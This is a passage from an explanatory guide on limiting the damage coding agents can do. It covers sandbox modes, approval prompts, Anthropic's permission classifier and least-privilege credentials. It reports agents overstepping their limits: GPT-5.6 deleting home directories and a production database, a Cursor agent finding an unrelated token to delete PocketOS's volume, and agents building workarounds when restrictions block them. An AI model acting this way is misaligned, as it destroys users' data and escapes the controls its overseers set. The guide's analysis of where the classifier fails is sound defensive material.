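This is a limit of any undo feature, but it explains only part of the result. Information leaks were slightly rarer with YoloFS than with no approval, at 23.9% against 27.2%, while harm from outbound network use rose from 9.6% to 19.2%. The largest increase was in destroyed files, from 14.9% to 27.7%, and the agent could have undone that damage. In the YoloFS-Ext runs, where the harm was always to files, the agent went back at least once in 66 of 102 tasks. Only three of those tasks ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 in which it never went back.

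Wu and colleagues also tested YoloFS without two of its main protections, the questions about sensitive files and the user's final review. The questions might have stopped some of the leaks, and the test counted damage that a careful user could still have rejected in the review. YoloFS ran inside Claude Code, while the run with no approval used a simpler harness. The difference of 1.5 percentage points between them is also well within the margin of error. SABER therefore gives little reason to think that YoloFS makes an agent more dangerous, but the result does suggest that an agent often fails to undo its own damage when nobody else checks.

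### What Caper has not shown

Each system ran each task only once, so another run could give somewhat different numbers. Wu and colleagues built one of the benchmarks and changed the scoring rules of the other, SABER, to remove false positives. Under SABER's original rules, Caper still had the lowest rate of harm, at 9.0% of tasks compared with 16.0% to 23.4% for the other six systems.

Neither benchmark includes an attacker who knows how Caper works. They could write a tool that detects the sandbox and does no harm there, or split the damage across several commands that each look harmless. Even without an attacker, tools can behave differently from day to day, and Caper's report describes a single run. Caper checks only shell commands, so the harness has to catch an editing tool that overwrites a settings file.

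Caper can restore only the files in its container. It can't reverse a request that has reached a remote service, so it switches the network off while a command runs. That would make everyday tasks such as downloading a package awkward, unless the developer allows a few trusted addresses. Its snapshots also stay on the machine where the agent is working, so if that machine's disk fails, the developer needs the commit on GitHub.

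## How much should the agent be allowed to do without asking?

A coding agent's permission settings can stop a damaging command from running, while checkpoints and snapshots help after the damage is done. One setting, the sandbox, determines what a command can do, such as which files it can change and whether it can use the network. A separate setting, the approval rule, determines when the agent has to stop and ask.

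Suppose the agent in the bookings project gets a path wrong and tries to delete the developer's family photographs. With a sandbox, the operating system blocks the deletion even if approval prompts are turned off. With prompts but no sandbox, the photographs survive only if the developer reads the command and notices the wrong path. A developer who is tired of interruptions can therefore turn off the prompts and keep the sandbox.

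### Codex's sandbox modes

Codex has three sandbox modes, which Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Filesystem Security*, compares:

| Mode | What commands can change | What commands can read | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read-only` | Nothing | Files anywhere on the computer | Off |
| `workspace-write` | The project folder and temporary folders | Files anywhere on the computer | Off unless the developer enables it |
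| `danger-full-access` | Anything the developer's account can change | Anything the account can read | On |

In the first two modes, the developer can add rules that hide particular files from the agent. A rule for `.env` files, for example, keeps the agent from reading the database password while it edits the program.

In `workspace-write` mode, commands can't change the project's `.git` folder. In a worktree, `.git` is a small file that points to the main repository, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex protects that repository too. Git has to write to `.git` to commit or do a hard reset, so the sandbox blocks both unless someone approves them.

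The sandbox doesn't protect the rest of the project this way. It allows `rm app.py` and `git clean -fdx` because neither changes `.git`. Together, the two commands would destroy the three hours of uncommitted edits, the untracked import script, the sample database and the password file.

OpenAI says the protection covers a `.git` at the top of a writable folder, so if the developer starts Codex in a parent folder that holds several projects, the repositories further down may not be protected. Starting Codex in the project's own top folder is safer.

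Developers can test the sandbox with a harmless command. On a Mac, this one tries to create an empty file in the home folder:

```
codex sandbox macos touch ~/sandbox-test
```

If the file appears, the sandbox isn't protecting the home folder. The sandbox may also fail to work inside a Docker container. In that case, OpenAI advises letting the container provide the isolation and running Codex with full access inside it. Any folder mounted from the laptop is still exposed.

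### When Codex asks

A separate setting controls the questions. With `on-request`, the usual choice, Codex works freely inside the project and asks before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network. With `untrusted`, it runs only commands that it knows to be safe and read-only without asking. With `never`, it doesn't ask at all, but the sandbox stays on. That suits an overnight run:

```
codex --sandbox workspace-write --ask-for-approval never
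```

If the tests need a package that isn't installed, the download fails and the agent has to work without it. This is annoying, but much less so than losing everything in the home folder. The option `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, or `--yolo` for short, removes both the approval prompts and the sandbox.

Codex's Auto-review feature can also send its approval requests to a second model. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead, high-risk ones need enough evidence that the user authorized them, and Auto-review always refuses critical ones. If the review crashes or times out, the action doesn't run.

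Auto-review checks only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. Deleting `dev.db` inside the project under `workspace-write` normally needs no approval, so Auto-review doesn't check it. Auto-review also can't help with `--yolo`, which turns off all approval requests.

### Claude Code's equivalents

Claude Code has an optional sandbox, but its main settings concern approval. In manual mode, it asks before it runs a command or changes a file. In auto mode, a model called a permission classifier reviews the riskier actions and decides in place of the user. In bypass mode, which developers start with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, Claude Code skips the permission prompts. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026.

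Bypass mode without a sandbox is the closest match to Codex's full access. Auto mode differs from `workspace-write` more than you might expect from the names, because its classifier can approve a command that affects any file on the computer. If the classifier approves a harmful command and there is no sandbox, nothing else limits the damage. Anthropic describes its sandbox as safe but hard to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network breaks the isolation.

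Here is what would happen to several actions in the bookings project:

| The agent tries to | Codex, `workspace-write` and `on-request` | Claude Code, auto mode without a sandbox | Full access or bypass mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite `app.py` with its editing tool | Goes ahead | Goes ahead without a check | Goes ahead |
| Run `rm dev.db` | Goes ahead | Classifier decides | Goes ahead |
| Delete `.git` | Needs approval | Classifier decides | Goes ahead |
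| Delete a folder outside the project | Needs approval | Classifier decides | Goes ahead |
| Download a package | Needs approval | Classifier decides, and normally allows packages the project already lists | Goes ahead |

### The GPT-5.6 deletions

In July 2026, several developers experienced what the last column describes. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models on 9 July. The next day Matt Shumer, an investor who runs the start-up OthersideAI, posted that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac.

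According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, Shumer was running Codex in Ultra, a high-autonomy mode, and the deletion happened during a clean-up task. A subagent reviewing the work filled in the wrong value for `$HOME` and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`, which deletes the folder and everything in it without using the Trash. Shumer stopped the command after it had deleted a large part of his files. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) reports that he acknowledged he had been using full access.

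Three days after Shumer's post, a Brazilian developer, Bruno Lemos, reported that the model had wiped his live production database. His screenshot shows the model's explanation that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", which cleared the tables. Integration tests check that the parts of a program work together, and they often empty a database first so that each run starts from the same state, which is fine with a test database. According to the article *Directory Change Triggered Failure*, Lemos was also using full access.

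Joey Kudish, another developer, said the model had finished his task correctly and then started a clean-up he hadn't asked for. It passed a wrong or incomplete path to a subagent, which began deleting files from his home directory. Kudish had backups and recovered.

On 16 July, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team at OpenAI, said the deletions described in "a handful of reports" happened most often when users had turned on full access and were running Codex with neither the sandbox nor Auto-review (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the model had tried to point `$HOME` to a temporary directory, made "an honest mistake", and deleted `$HOME` instead.

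`$HOME` is an environment variable that contains the path of the user's home directory. Many programs save their settings there, so pointing `$HOME` to another folder during a test is a reasonable way to protect the real settings. Suppose an agent does this with `HOME=/tmp/test-home`, then cleans up in a separate command with `rm -rf "$HOME"`. If both commands run in the same shell, only the temporary folder is deleted. But if the second runs in a new shell where the change no longer applies, it deletes the real home directory. Claude deleted Guillemot's home directory in August through a similar mix-up with a variable.

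Sottiaux's explanation fits Shumer's accident well. It may fit Kudish's, though something else could have caused a wrong path. It doesn't explain how Lemos lost a database. Its wording, "most commonly", also allows for other cases, although Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* changed that to "almost always".

*The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) goes further, claiming that none of the reported deletions happened while Codex's sandbox or approval prompts were on. This is plausible for the home directories, because `workspace-write` would have blocked a command to delete one. If Lemos's database was on another machine, the default network block would probably have kept the tests from reaching it too. But the claim rests on what people chose to post, and nobody has said how many full-access sessions ended without trouble, so we can't tell from the reports how likely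 an accident is in that mode.

An earlier model had done this before GPT-5.6. In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a student describes asking Codex, running what he calls GPT Codex 5.4, to delete unnecessary files from his project. Codex started deleting his C drive, and he lost about 700 GB. He noticed only when error messages appeared for files that Windows blocked it from deleting.

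### What OpenAI changed

In July, Sottiaux promised to update the standing instructions that Codex sends to the model, steer more users toward safer permission modes and add safeguards to the harness. Two second-hand summaries describe what followed in August. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* lists three changes, and Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which relies on reporting by The Decoder, adds detail on deletions and a change to full access:

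- The instructions tell Codex not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME` for temporary work.
- Codex has stronger automatic checks on high-risk deletion commands, and verifies the target of a deletion before running it.
- OpenAI added safety training to discourage destructive behaviour.
- OpenAI closed a path by which Codex could enter full access without the user intending it.

New instructions and training make a mistake less likely, but they don't limit what a mistake can destroy. The check on deletions is more direct, but it only works if it recognizes the deletion, and an agent can also delete files through a script. The change to full access may matter most, since it keeps people from leaving the sandbox by accident. Neither summary gives a figure for how much rarer deletions have become.

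*Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) describes another loss, on 4 August, that had a different cause. A Codex user on Windows asked the agent to audit the records of earlier sessions. Those records included Codex's own safety instructions, whose text contained a destructive command. Bash, the program that runs terminal commands, executed part of the records as code, which deleted the user's home directory. A rule about reusing `$HOME` would not obviously have prevented this, because the agent was not trying to delete anything.

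Complaints have continued with newer models. In an unverified GitHub issue titled *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger claims that GPT-6 Sol caused more than $10,000 of damage after being asked to restart a server.

### How well do people catch dangerous commands?

If full access is too risky, the traditional alternative is to have the developer approve each command. Anthropic tested how well this works with 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its permission classifier.

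The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this test, requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone.

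The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. People understandably tire of reviewing commands, since a tester who has approved 50 harmless ones in a row has good reason to expect the next to be harmless too.

Real developers may do better than 13.6%, because the testers were working in an unfamiliar environment set up for the study, with no files of their own to lose. Somebody who had typed the appointments into `dev.db` by hand would probably look harder at a command to delete it. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. Anthropic also sells the product that did better, and it published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is large enough that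 even a good deal of bias wouldn't erase it, but its exact size isn't a reliable measure of the difference in ordinary work.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users had picked their own mode, and the gap could be due to that alone if those who expect to do something risky prefer to approve commands themselves.

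### How the classifier decides, and what it misses

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification can't influence the decision. It also removes command output, partly because an attacker could hide instructions there. But if the user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks one from a list, the classifier can't check whether the agent picked the right job, because the list was in the removed output.

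More than twenty default rules describe what to block, including force pushes that overwrite history, mass deletion of cloud storage and pushes straight to `main`. The classifier is supposed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized. "Clean up my branches", for example, doesn't authorize deleting a whole batch of them.

Each action first goes through a quick yes-or-no check that leans toward blocking. If that check flags the action, the model looks again and reasons about it at length. Anthropic measured both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real actions in which Claude had overreached:

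| | Harmless calls wrongly blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets more of the dangerous actions through. In a session of 250 harmless calls, the quick check alone would wrongly block about 21, while both stages together would block one. Anthropic's decision to accept this tradeoff is understandable, because people who get 21 false alarms in a session will look for a way to switch the classifier off.

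The 17% is about nine of the 52 actions, a sample small enough that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The classifier missed a smaller share of commands, 11%, in the study with paid testers, perhaps because those commands were clearly dangerous. Real overreach often looks like sensible problem-solving. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, it accepted a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission for a force push.

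The 52 actions can't show whether people would have done better, because Anthropic collected some of them from sessions where an employee had already caught and refused the action. Anthropic says auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. It compares well with running no checks, and with the inattentive approval most people give after dozens of prompts.

Ji and colleagues (2026) and Wu and colleagues have both tested auto mode independently of Anthropic. Wu and colleagues compared it with Caper and showed that auto mode stops little of the damage hidden inside a tool.

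When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code gives the agent the reason and lets it try another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. In an unattended run where it can't ask, it ends the session, which may leave the work half-finished.

### Why edits inside the project skip the check

Claude Code's editing tools can change project files without the classifier's approval. This saves time but relies on the developer to review the edits through version control, so it makes sense mainly when the developer has committed first.

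If the agent rewrites half of `app.py` while the file contains the developer's three hours of uncommitted edits, `git diff` shows both sets of changes mixed together, and git can't separate them. Claude Code's `/rewind` might recover the developer's edits if the checkpoint still exists. If the developer had committed at 18:00, `git diff` would show only the agent's changes, and `git restore` would undo them.

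The agent could also overwrite the untracked `import_csv.py` without a prompt, without a check and without any trace in the diff.

Since the first version, Anthropic has started giving the classifier the repository's git status before a command that could discard edits, such as `git reset --hard`. The status shows what uncommitted work the command would destroy. The classifier doesn't get this information before ordinary edits.

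Codex's check for version control at launch has a similar weakness, because a folder passes even if its last commit is a month old. Neither product's settings can show the developer that the agent is about to change the only good copy of a file.

### Who is responsible for the losses?

After the GPT-5.6 deletions, some people blamed the users. Shumer had chosen a mode that OpenAI labels as dangerous and doesn't recommend. OpenAI had also warned in a system card before the release that the model could assume an action was permitted unless someone had explicitly prohibited it, and had recommended supervision for longer coding jobs. Kudish had taken the basic precaution of keeping backups, which were enough to recover from the same kind of accident. In the forum thread *CODEX deletes entire file on accident. Says '..my mistake.'*, one user simply advises others to use source control and "commit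 often".

Some users blame themselves for data loss. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user had given Codex full access and asked it to "clean generated/source-control junk". He thought his wording might have caused the deletion of a folder outside the project.

According to Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare*, Lemos at first defended the model in an internal discussion after Shumer's accident, arguing that the user's settings were the problem. He later lost his own database.

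Others hold OpenAI responsible. Another user in the "my mistake" thread calls the Codex application "completely irresponsible" because one wrong output can wipe a drive. Ammon News' *OpenAI gives warning about potentially disastrous ChatGPT behaviour* (2026) reports that Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, said the incidents showed that "current AI cannot be trusted". The student who lost 700 GB asked OpenAI to add safeguards for deletions from certain directories.

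OpenAI has conceded part of this. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, Sottiaux wrote that this was "not how we want the system to behave", even in full access without safeguards. The company had known about the general problem for some time, as its system card for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, already had a section on avoiding data-destructive actions. But a warning in a system card is a weak defence, because few developers read one before they update their tools. One detail from the card that would have been useful to them, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, is that instructions to be especially persistent make the behaviour worse.

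The weakest argument against users is that they should have been watching. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even when prompted to approve them, and full access has no prompts. It is fairer to blame users for keeping valuable files in only one place, which they could have fixed in a few minutes. OpenAI is responsible for the deletion itself, since even careful users could not have stopped the model from confusing two directories. Its responsibility is greater where Codex put users into full access by accident.

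OpenAI is stricter with its own staff. In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, published two months before the deletions, OpenAI (2026) describes a configuration that allows only `read-only` and `workspace-write`, with Auto-review switched on. Administrators enforce the limit on sandbox modes, and employees can't override it. Other companies can do the same with one line in Codex's `requirements.toml` file:

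```
allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]
```

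## Which credentials and systems should the agent be unable to reach?

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. The agent did this with a single request to Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, using a token it had found on the developer's computer. A sandbox that limits only which files a command can change would not have prevented this.

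### How PocketOS lost its database

Most of the details come from the company's founder. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes the following chain of events, which several precautions could have broken:

1. Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a copy of the service for trying out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, which is a disk rented from a cloud provider. If staging had been in a separate account, that volume would probably have held only test data.
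2. The agent looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It would have found nothing if the token had been in a password manager, or if the agent had been in a container without that file.
3. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he didn't know it could also delete volumes. A token that could change only domains would have been no use to the agent.
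4. Railway's API, the interface that programs use, deleted the volume immediately. Railway's website already held deletions for 48 hours, and the same delay in the API would have let Crane cancel.
5. Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they disappeared too. A nightly copy with another company would have limited the loss to a day's bookings.

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, a Saturday, the rental companies had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

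Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported on 30 April that both Crane and Railway said the deleted data was back. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable, but that the company keeps additional backups at another site in case of disasters.

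Crane writes that nobody can limit a Railway token and that every one is "effectively root". Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed and the one used here had the broadest scope available, though he concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the ordinary tokens Abdelwahab lists differ in which projects they can reach, and he doesn't mention one that can change domains but not delete volumes.

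Crane also published the agent's "confession", in which it says it guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it's true.

### How DataTalks.Club lost its database

Two months earlier, Claude Code had deleted another company's database, in that case with access the owner had given it. The company was DataTalks.Club, which offers courses in data engineering and machine learning. Alexey Grigorev, who runs it, manages its servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources according to a written configuration. Terraform records what it has created in a state file, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything listed in that file.

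Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, traces the accident to an attempt to save $5 to $10 a month by having a second website share the course platform's network. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he started work on a new laptop, forgetting that the Terraform state file was still on the old one. Without that file, Terraform began to build everything from scratch. Grigorev stopped it and told Claude to delete only the duplicates.

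During the clean-up, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new laptop. Claude unpacked it, and the old state file, which listed the entire live platform, replaced the new one. Claude then said that `terraform destroy` would be a cleaner way to finish. Grigorev didn't notice that the state file had changed, thought the suggestion was logical and let Claude run the command. It deleted the servers, the network and a database with two and a half years of students' work, along with the database's automatic snapshots.

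The "small setup mistake on a new laptop" that Fortune (2026) blames is only part of the explanation. With the new state file, `terraform destroy` would have removed only the duplicates. The command became dangerous when the old state file was added to the same folder.

In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev adds that he had switched off Claude Code's permission checks. He had also told it not to touch production. But he saw and agreed with the proposal to run `terraform destroy`, so an approval prompt might not have saved the database either.

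Grigorev paid for a better AWS support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, and support answered in 40 minutes. AWS still had a snapshot that he couldn't see in his own account. AWS restored it 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

Both companies recovered data from a copy they hadn't known about, but other customers can't count on having one. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a database volume through the same API command. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

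### What a pushed repository would have saved

Crane and Grigorev could have pushed every commit and still lost their data. A repository may hold the code that creates the database's empty tables, but the rows customers add later go into the database, not into a commit.

While Grigorev waited for AWS, he rebuilt other parts of his platform from his written Terraform configuration, which he says went relatively quickly.

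### Separating development from production

The most reliable precaution is to give the agent no route to the live system. The developer can open separate accounts with the cloud provider for development and production, each with its own login. The development account has its own database, filled with invented appointments. Even with every password in that account, the agent can delete only what a script can rebuild.

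Two environments inside one account give less protection than separate accounts, because an account-wide token can access both. Grigorev had separate databases for development and production, but the same Terraform state file covered both, so one command could delete everything.

As on GitHub, the agent should have its own login instead of using the developer's. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes this for companies, with a fixed upper limit on what each agent's identity can do. AWS already supports it because its permission system can treat a program as a user. If something goes wrong, the developer can cancel the agent's login and keep working with their own.

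### Narrowing one token to one task

Suppose the bookings site runs on Railway and its staging copy won't start. The developer asks the agent to find out why. The same Railway account also contains the live site, a bakery's website and a workspace shared with another client. Abdelwahab describes tokens at several levels, which would expose the following:

| Token | What the agent could damage |
|---|---|
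| Whole account | Everything, including the other client's projects |
| One workspace | The live and staging bookings sites and the bakery's site |
| One project | The live and staging bookings sites |
| One project, staging only | The staging bookings site |

The last token is enough for the task. The agent may still be able to delete the staging database with it, but the developer can refill the database from a file of sample data.

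Later, the agent needs to check how the live database stores late appointments. It doesn't need a Railway token for this, or the password in `.env`, which can change anything in the database. If the site uses PostgreSQL, the developer can create a separate login:

```
CREATE ROLE agent_read LOGIN PASSWORD '...'
  VALID UNTIL '2026-10-07 20:00';
GRANT SELECT (id, starts_at) ON appointments TO agent_read;
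```

With this login, the agent can read two columns of the appointments table. It can't change or delete an appointment or see a customer's name, and after 8 p.m. it can't open a new connection with that password. To test the limit, the developer can log in as `agent_read` and run `DELETE FROM appointments WHERE false;`. The database should return a permission error. Even if the limit isn't working, the command won't delete anything, because no row meets the condition.

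It isn't always clear which permission is the smallest, and a provider's labels may not help. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), Microsoft rates two grants at the same level even though one reaches 355 endpoints (separate functions of a service) and the other reaches 11. A developer can find out which permissions a task needs by removing one at a time and running the task again, as Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) do in *Aletheia*. If the result still passes its tests, the task didn't need that permission. They designed this method to catch malicious instructions in a project's files, but it would work equally well for trimming an agent's access to staging.

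An expiry time protects against forgotten tokens. If Crane's token had expired an hour after he changed his domains, it would have been useless by the time the agent found it. *CreepScope* (2026) compares several arrangements, from full access throughout a task to permissions that expire after a single step. The strictest arrangement works only because the test specifies in advance which permission each step needs. Nobody has that list in real work, so an expiry of an hour or a day is more practical.

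### Keeping secrets where the agent can't read them

Listing `.env` in `.gitignore` keeps the password off GitHub, but the agent can still open the file. Moving the password to an environment variable doesn't help if the agent runs in the same terminal, because it can print every variable with `env`. *Coding Agent Sandboxes Don't Solve Credential Authorization*, a post on the software vendor Permit.io's blog, lists other places developers tend to overlook, such as logged-in browser sessions.

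The developer can run a few checks in the terminal that the agent will use:

```
env | cut -d= -f1
gh auth status
aws sts get-caller-identity
```

The first command prints the names of the environment variables without most of their values. The second shows whether GitHub's command-line tool is logged in, and the third shows which AWS identity the agent would use. The last two should fail if the task needs neither service. These checks won't find a token in an old settings file, so running the agent in a container that holds only the project and the credentials for the task is safer.

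*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent, however clever, can't misuse a credential that doesn't exist in its environment. But the developer has to account for every copy. In the PocketOS case, the domain token was on the disk even though, as far as Crane's post shows, nobody had given it to the agent.

Railway offers a remote MCP server that avoids storing tokens on disk. The developer logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can use, and the server issues short-lived tokens. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong thing, so Abdelwahab's claim that the server's predefined set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. If the agent also has a terminal, it can still use any older token it finds on the computer.

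### Deletion protection and independent backups

After the PocketOS accident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. During the delay, Railway preserves the data but freezes the volume, according to a reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*. Somebody has to notice the deletion within that time, so a developer who returns on Monday morning is too late to recover a volume that an agent deleted on Friday evening.

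AWS's deletion protection has no such time limit and blocks the deletion of a database until somebody turns it off. Grigorev enabled it, along with a similar setting in Terraform, but notes that a command can remove both. The agent's login therefore shouldn't be able to change either setting.

The developer can run backups from a new account with a different provider. Each night, a scheduled job there connects to the live database with a read-only login, copies it with `pg_dump` and saves the copy in a new dated file. The developer keeps the backup account's login in a password manager and never puts it on the laptop or the live server. An agent that finds every password on the laptop could then delete the live database but not the copies.

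Grigorev also tests his backups. About an hour after the nightly backup, a script builds a new database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. The script counts the rows in one table to check that the new database works, then stops that database to save money. This gives him a recent copy that he could use if the live database failed. He also exports a copy every night to file storage that has no connection to the database or Terraform.

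He moved the state file from his laptop to shared storage, and he now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself. The second website has its own Terraform project but is still in the same AWS account. He told Rootly that he would use separate accounts with a larger team, but would rather accept the risk when it's just one person. An agent with his full AWS login might still be able to delete the exports along with the database.

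### Can agents choose their own limits?

Setting permissions for every task is tedious. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* uses AuthBench, a benchmark of 120 terminal tasks, to test whether agents can do it themselves. A model reads the task and information about the computer, then lists the files that the agent may read, change or execute. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task. Test programs check whether the agent can finish the task with the permissions the model listed and whether an attack would succeed.

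The models often left out permissions that the task needed and granted sensitive ones that it didn't. In the bookings project, a model might forget the folder of packages that the tests depend on and still allow access to `.env`. A general instruction to be stricter wouldn't fix such a list, because the list is already too strict in places. More reasoning didn't fix the problem either, and it made each model more consistent in its own kind of mistake, with some granting too much and others too little.

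Splitting the job into two steps worked better. The model first worked through the task and listed everything it might need, then checked each entry and removed any it couldn't justify. This raised success on tasks with sensitive files by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and made attacks less successful for every model tested.

AuthBench covers files on one computer, so it doesn't directly show how well a model would choose a cloud token. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) provides similar evidence, citing a benchmark in which ten leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, showed substantial excess access. For now, it seems reasonable to let an agent suggest a list of permissions, but a person should decide which ones it gets.

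### What restrictions cost

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much restrictions interfere with an agent's work. They ran 12 models in coding agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, three times each at three levels of restriction. At the first level, agents had administrator rights and open access to files and the network. The second level removed the administrator rights. The third also made most of the disk read-only and limited the network to 205 approved domains and the agent vendor's own domain.

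Under the strictest level, all 12 solved fewer tasks and cost more to run. These three had the extreme results:

| Model and agent | Change in success rate (percentage points) | Change in cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | −7.1 | +167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | −18.0 | +16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | −18.3 | +21.4% |

Seven of the tasks were impossible under the strict rules. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. About three-quarters of that drop had appeared by the second level, where the agents lost only their administrator rights. Agents on a laptop usually don't have those rights, so a developer who adds the remaining restrictions may see a smaller drop.

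The agents rarely gave up when a restriction blocked them. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 restricted runs of two tasks and found that nearly all the extra cost came from building workarounds, such as compiling a tool from source when the agent couldn't download it. The typical cost of a run roughly tripled on both tasks. The success rate hardly changed on one task and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. The PocketOS agent's search for another token was also a workaround, so removing a credential from one file isn't enough if another file the agent can read contains a copy.

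A developer can often predict which tasks the restrictions will make harder. On the 50 tasks where the benchmark's own solution still worked under the strict rules, the agents' success rate barely changed (73.8% to 71.8%). On the 32 that needed a different solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. So before an overnight run, it's worth running the project's normal build and tests inside the restricted environment. If a download fails, the developer can approve that one address instead of opening the whole network.

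Davidovich and colleagues didn't vary the agents' credentials or test whether the restrictions prevent damage. Even the strictest level let agents read files anywhere on the disk, so it wouldn't have hidden Crane's token, although the network limits might have blocked the request to Railway. They also didn't measure how long the restrictions take to set up. The read-only database login above takes a few minutes to set up, but a second cloud account with its own database and sample data could easily take a day.

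Withholding the live database's password probably causes fewer failed tasks than closing the network, because most programming work doesn't need the password. The agent can fix the bookings site's dates using invented appointments as test data. If the fix also requires migrating the live database, the agent can write the migration and test it in staging, and the developer can back up the database and run the migration in production.

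## Does a precise task prompt prevent damage?

An underspecified prompt leaves the target, scope or stopping point of a task open, so the agent has to ask or guess. If it guesses, it can delete the wrong files even with narrow permissions.

"Clean up the old files" doesn't specify which files to clean up, what to do with them or when to stop. In the bookings project, the developer might mean last summer's test results, but `dev.db` hasn't changed for months and `.env` is older still, so both also fit the description. "Clean up" could mean deleting the files, archiving them or renaming them more clearly. The job also has no clear end, so an agent that has removed some files might go on to delete the code that mentions them.

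An agent can guess wrong and still appear to have succeeded. In the clean-up test by Qu and colleagues, most of the agents removed the junk but also removed `.env.old`.

### Rewriting "clean up the old files"

Suppose the bookings tests write a file of invented appointments to the `exports` folder every day and name it after the date, for example `2026-08-14.csv`. The same folder contains `summary.csv`, which the developer edits by hand. A more precise request would be:

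> In `bookings/exports`, find the CSV files whose names contain a date before 1 September 2026. Keep `summary.csv`, and don't change anything outside this folder. Show me the list and wait for my answer. Then move those files to `bookings/exports/trash` without overwriting anything. Stop there. If something blocks you, tell me instead of working around it.

| Phrase | Wrong action it rules out |
|---|---|
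| "In `bookings/exports`" | Choosing `dev.db`, `.env` or a file in another project |
| "whose names contain a date before 1 September 2026" | Treating a file as old because nobody has edited it lately |
| "Keep `summary.csv`" | Moving every CSV file in the folder |
| "don't change anything outside this folder" | Editing the program that writes the exports |
| "Show me the list and wait for my answer" | Acting on a misreading before the developer can correct it |
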